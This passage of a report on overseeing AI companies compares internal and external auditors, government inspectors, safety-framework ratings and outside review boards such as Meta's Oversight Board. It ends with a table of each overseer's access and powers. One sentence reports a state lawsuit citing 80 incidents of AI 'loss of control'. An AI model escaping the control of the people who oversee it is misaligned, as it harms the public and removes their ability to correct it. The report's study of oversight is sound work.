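Schuett warns that senior managers can capture internal auditors, who may also lack the skill to recognise a bad safety practice. The board could help by controlling the chief auditor's appointment, pay and dismissal, but it would need directors willing to support an auditor against a popular chief executive. Schuett cites studies linking internal audit with better fraud prevention and stronger internal controls. However, these studies come from ordinary companies, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors.

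External auditors can disagree with managers more easily because they work for another organisation. Since 2002, US law has required a listed company's audit committee to hire, pay and oversee the firm that audits its accounts. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed in September 2026, similarly pairs an external auditor with a board committee. In principle, the auditor gives the committee technical knowledge that part-time directors lack, and the committee has the authority to act on it.

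The accord is voluntary and lacks clear rules for how auditors should carry out reviews. A company could therefore choose a friendly auditor, give it a narrow question and claim to have kept its promise. OpenAI has said its agreements with the four assessors support its commitments under the accord. Those assessors will examine important problems, but none is auditing the company's safety practices as a whole.

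A law could make audits compulsory. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers of the most powerful models to hire an outside auditor every year. Illinois legislators have also considered audits of AI developers, in SB 315. An audit requirement is only a start, because a company that chooses, pays and can replace its auditor still has a lot of influence over the result. Lawmakers could let the regulator assign the auditor, or at least require the company to explain why it dismissed one.

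### What companies' safety policies promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies in which 12 AI companies say how they will manage catastrophic risks. It used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

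OpenAI scored 90% on the criterion for a board committee that oversees risk, Anthropic scored 25%, and nine companies scored 10% or less. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero, and Anthropic had the highest score, at 75%.

These are ratings of documents, so they don't measure how anyone behaved. A company could score zero despite having an excellent board committee if its safety policy doesn't mention it, or score 90% with a committee that never asks a difficult question. OpenAI's safety policy earned 90% for its description of a board committee, even though it left out the committee's power to halt a release. The score also couldn't be used to predict whether staff would tell the committee about warning signs in 2026.

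The ratings are still useful for finding promises that outsiders can later check. They also suggest that AI companies could make much better promises by copying one another. A company that adopted the best governance commitment any of the 12 had made on each criterion would score 75% for governance, while the median company scored 20%.

### Inspectors with legal powers

Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which government examiners work inside the largest banks. The comparison holds for access but not for authority, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and their agency can order the bank to make changes.

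The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant. Each plant must give them office space and the same immediate access that regular employees have. Plant staff may not warn one another that an inspector is coming. Plant owners pay most of the NRC's costs through fees, but the NRC chooses the inspectors and limits how long they stay at one site so that they do not become too close to the people they inspect.

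Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through most of the thickness of the reactor's steel lid. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had inspectors at the plant throughout. A few months earlier, its staff had drafted an order to shut the reactor down for checks by the end of 2001, but the agency let the reactor run until February. The NRC hesitated to impose an expensive shutdown even though it had more power than any AI evaluator has.

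The effect of inspectors is easier to measure in banking, where there are many more companies. Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2020), in *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, used the fact that Federal Reserve supervisors spend more time on the largest banks in each district. The study compared banks that were among the largest in their district with similar banks that ranked lower because their districts had bigger banks. Those that received more attention made less risky loans and suffered less in downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits.

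This is encouraging, because studies of intense monitoring by boards found that it hurt company value and innovation. But bank examiners have decades of data on which loans go bad, and they know what a safe bank looks like. Inspectors at an AI company would have much less experience. They might ask for more paperwork without making a model safer, at least at first.

AI companies in the United States have no comparable federal inspectors. States can sue them, as California did with OpenAI in November 2026. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and may lead it to change, but states usually sue after something has gone wrong, while a resident inspector would have a chance to act earlier.

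Government inspectors would probably leak less to competitors than directors with ties to those competitors, since inspectors face legal penalties for disclosing companies' secrets. They may also tell the public less. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes most of its inspection reports, but US bank examiners keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, partly to avoid causing a panic. Legislators who created AI inspectors would have to choose between these approaches. Test results and unresolved faults seem suitable to publish once others can no longer exploit them, but training methods do not.

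### Review boards at Meta and Google

Companies have also created boards of outsiders that are separate from the board of directors. The best known is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays for the Oversight Board through a trust it set up with $130 million, and cannot dismiss members for rulings it dislikes.

Meta has promised to obey the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts, unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, which Meta is free to reject. In its annual report for 2022, the board said that users had submitted nearly 1.3 million appeals that year. It published 12 decisions and overturned Meta's in nine of them. By early April 2023, it had made 191 recommendations. Meta had fully or partly carried out, or reported progress on, about two-thirds of them.

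Two-thirds is a good record for advice that Meta could have ignored. But the figure gives a small change to a rule's wording the same weight as an expensive reform, and it includes changes that Meta had reported progress on but not finished. It also excludes matters that Meta never brought to the board. In January 2025, Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. The board later criticised it for announcing the changes hastily.

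The board also depends on Meta for information. In 2021, The Wall Street Journal used leaked documents to reveal how widely Meta applied a programme that gave celebrities and politicians special treatment. The board then complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about the programme. The board's independent funding and binding decisions had not helped it discover what Meta chose to leave out.

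An AI company could set up a similar board to rule on model releases, but the board would have to rule before the release, when the evidence is hardest to get. Meta can restore a post months after removing it by mistake, but an AI company may be unable to undo the harm from a dangerous model. The board would also need technical staff, since its members would have to judge test results rather than posts that anyone can read.

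In March 2019, Google announced an eight-member outside council to advise it on the ethics of AI. The council could not block anything and was due to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Another member withdrew. Google cancelled the council nine days after announcing it.

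Google alone had created the council and could end it. It also seems to have thought little about how its staff would react to the members. OpenAI's independent directors had far more legal power in 2023, yet two of the three lost their seats after employees turned against them. A contract, a trust or a law can protect a review board from a chief executive who changes their mind, but the board will still struggle if the people who run the tests do not trust it.

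### How the options compare

The table compares these overseers with directors and board observers as of November 2026. The terms for outside auditors vary most because the White House accord largely leaves them to the companies.

| Overseer | What they see | What they can stop | Who pays and who can remove them | What they may publish | What protects competitors' secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
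| Voting director | Company records, mostly on request | One vote on board decisions; OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release | The company pays; whoever elects the director can usually remove them | Nothing confidential without authority | Duty of loyalty; ban on serving two large competitors |
| Board observer | What the contract allows | Nothing | The contract decides | What the contract allows | Confidentiality terms; exclusion from some meetings |
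| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and staff, but not model architecture | Nothing | METR's funders pay; access depends on Anthropic | Its findings, with redactions in set categories | Off-limits material; METR's confidentiality levels |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, records and staff | Nothing | Funding varies; access depends on OpenAI | Findings, with redactions and other limits | OpenAI's control over access |
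| Internal auditor | Risk management across the company | Nothing directly; reports to the board | The company pays; the board should control dismissal | Normally nothing | Duties as an employee |
| External auditor | Whatever the agreed audit covers | Nothing directly; reports to a board committee | The company usually pays and chooses | What the contract or law allows | Confidentiality terms |
| Nuclear or bank inspector | Whatever the law requires the company to show | The agency can order changes or a shutdown | Mostly industry fees; the agency assigns and removes | Most nuclear reports, but not bank ratings | Legal penalties for disclosure |
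| Meta's Oversight Board | What Meta supplies, plus its own research | Meta's decisions on individual posts | A trust that Meta funds; the trustees can remove members | Its decisions and recommendations | It needs few technical secrets |
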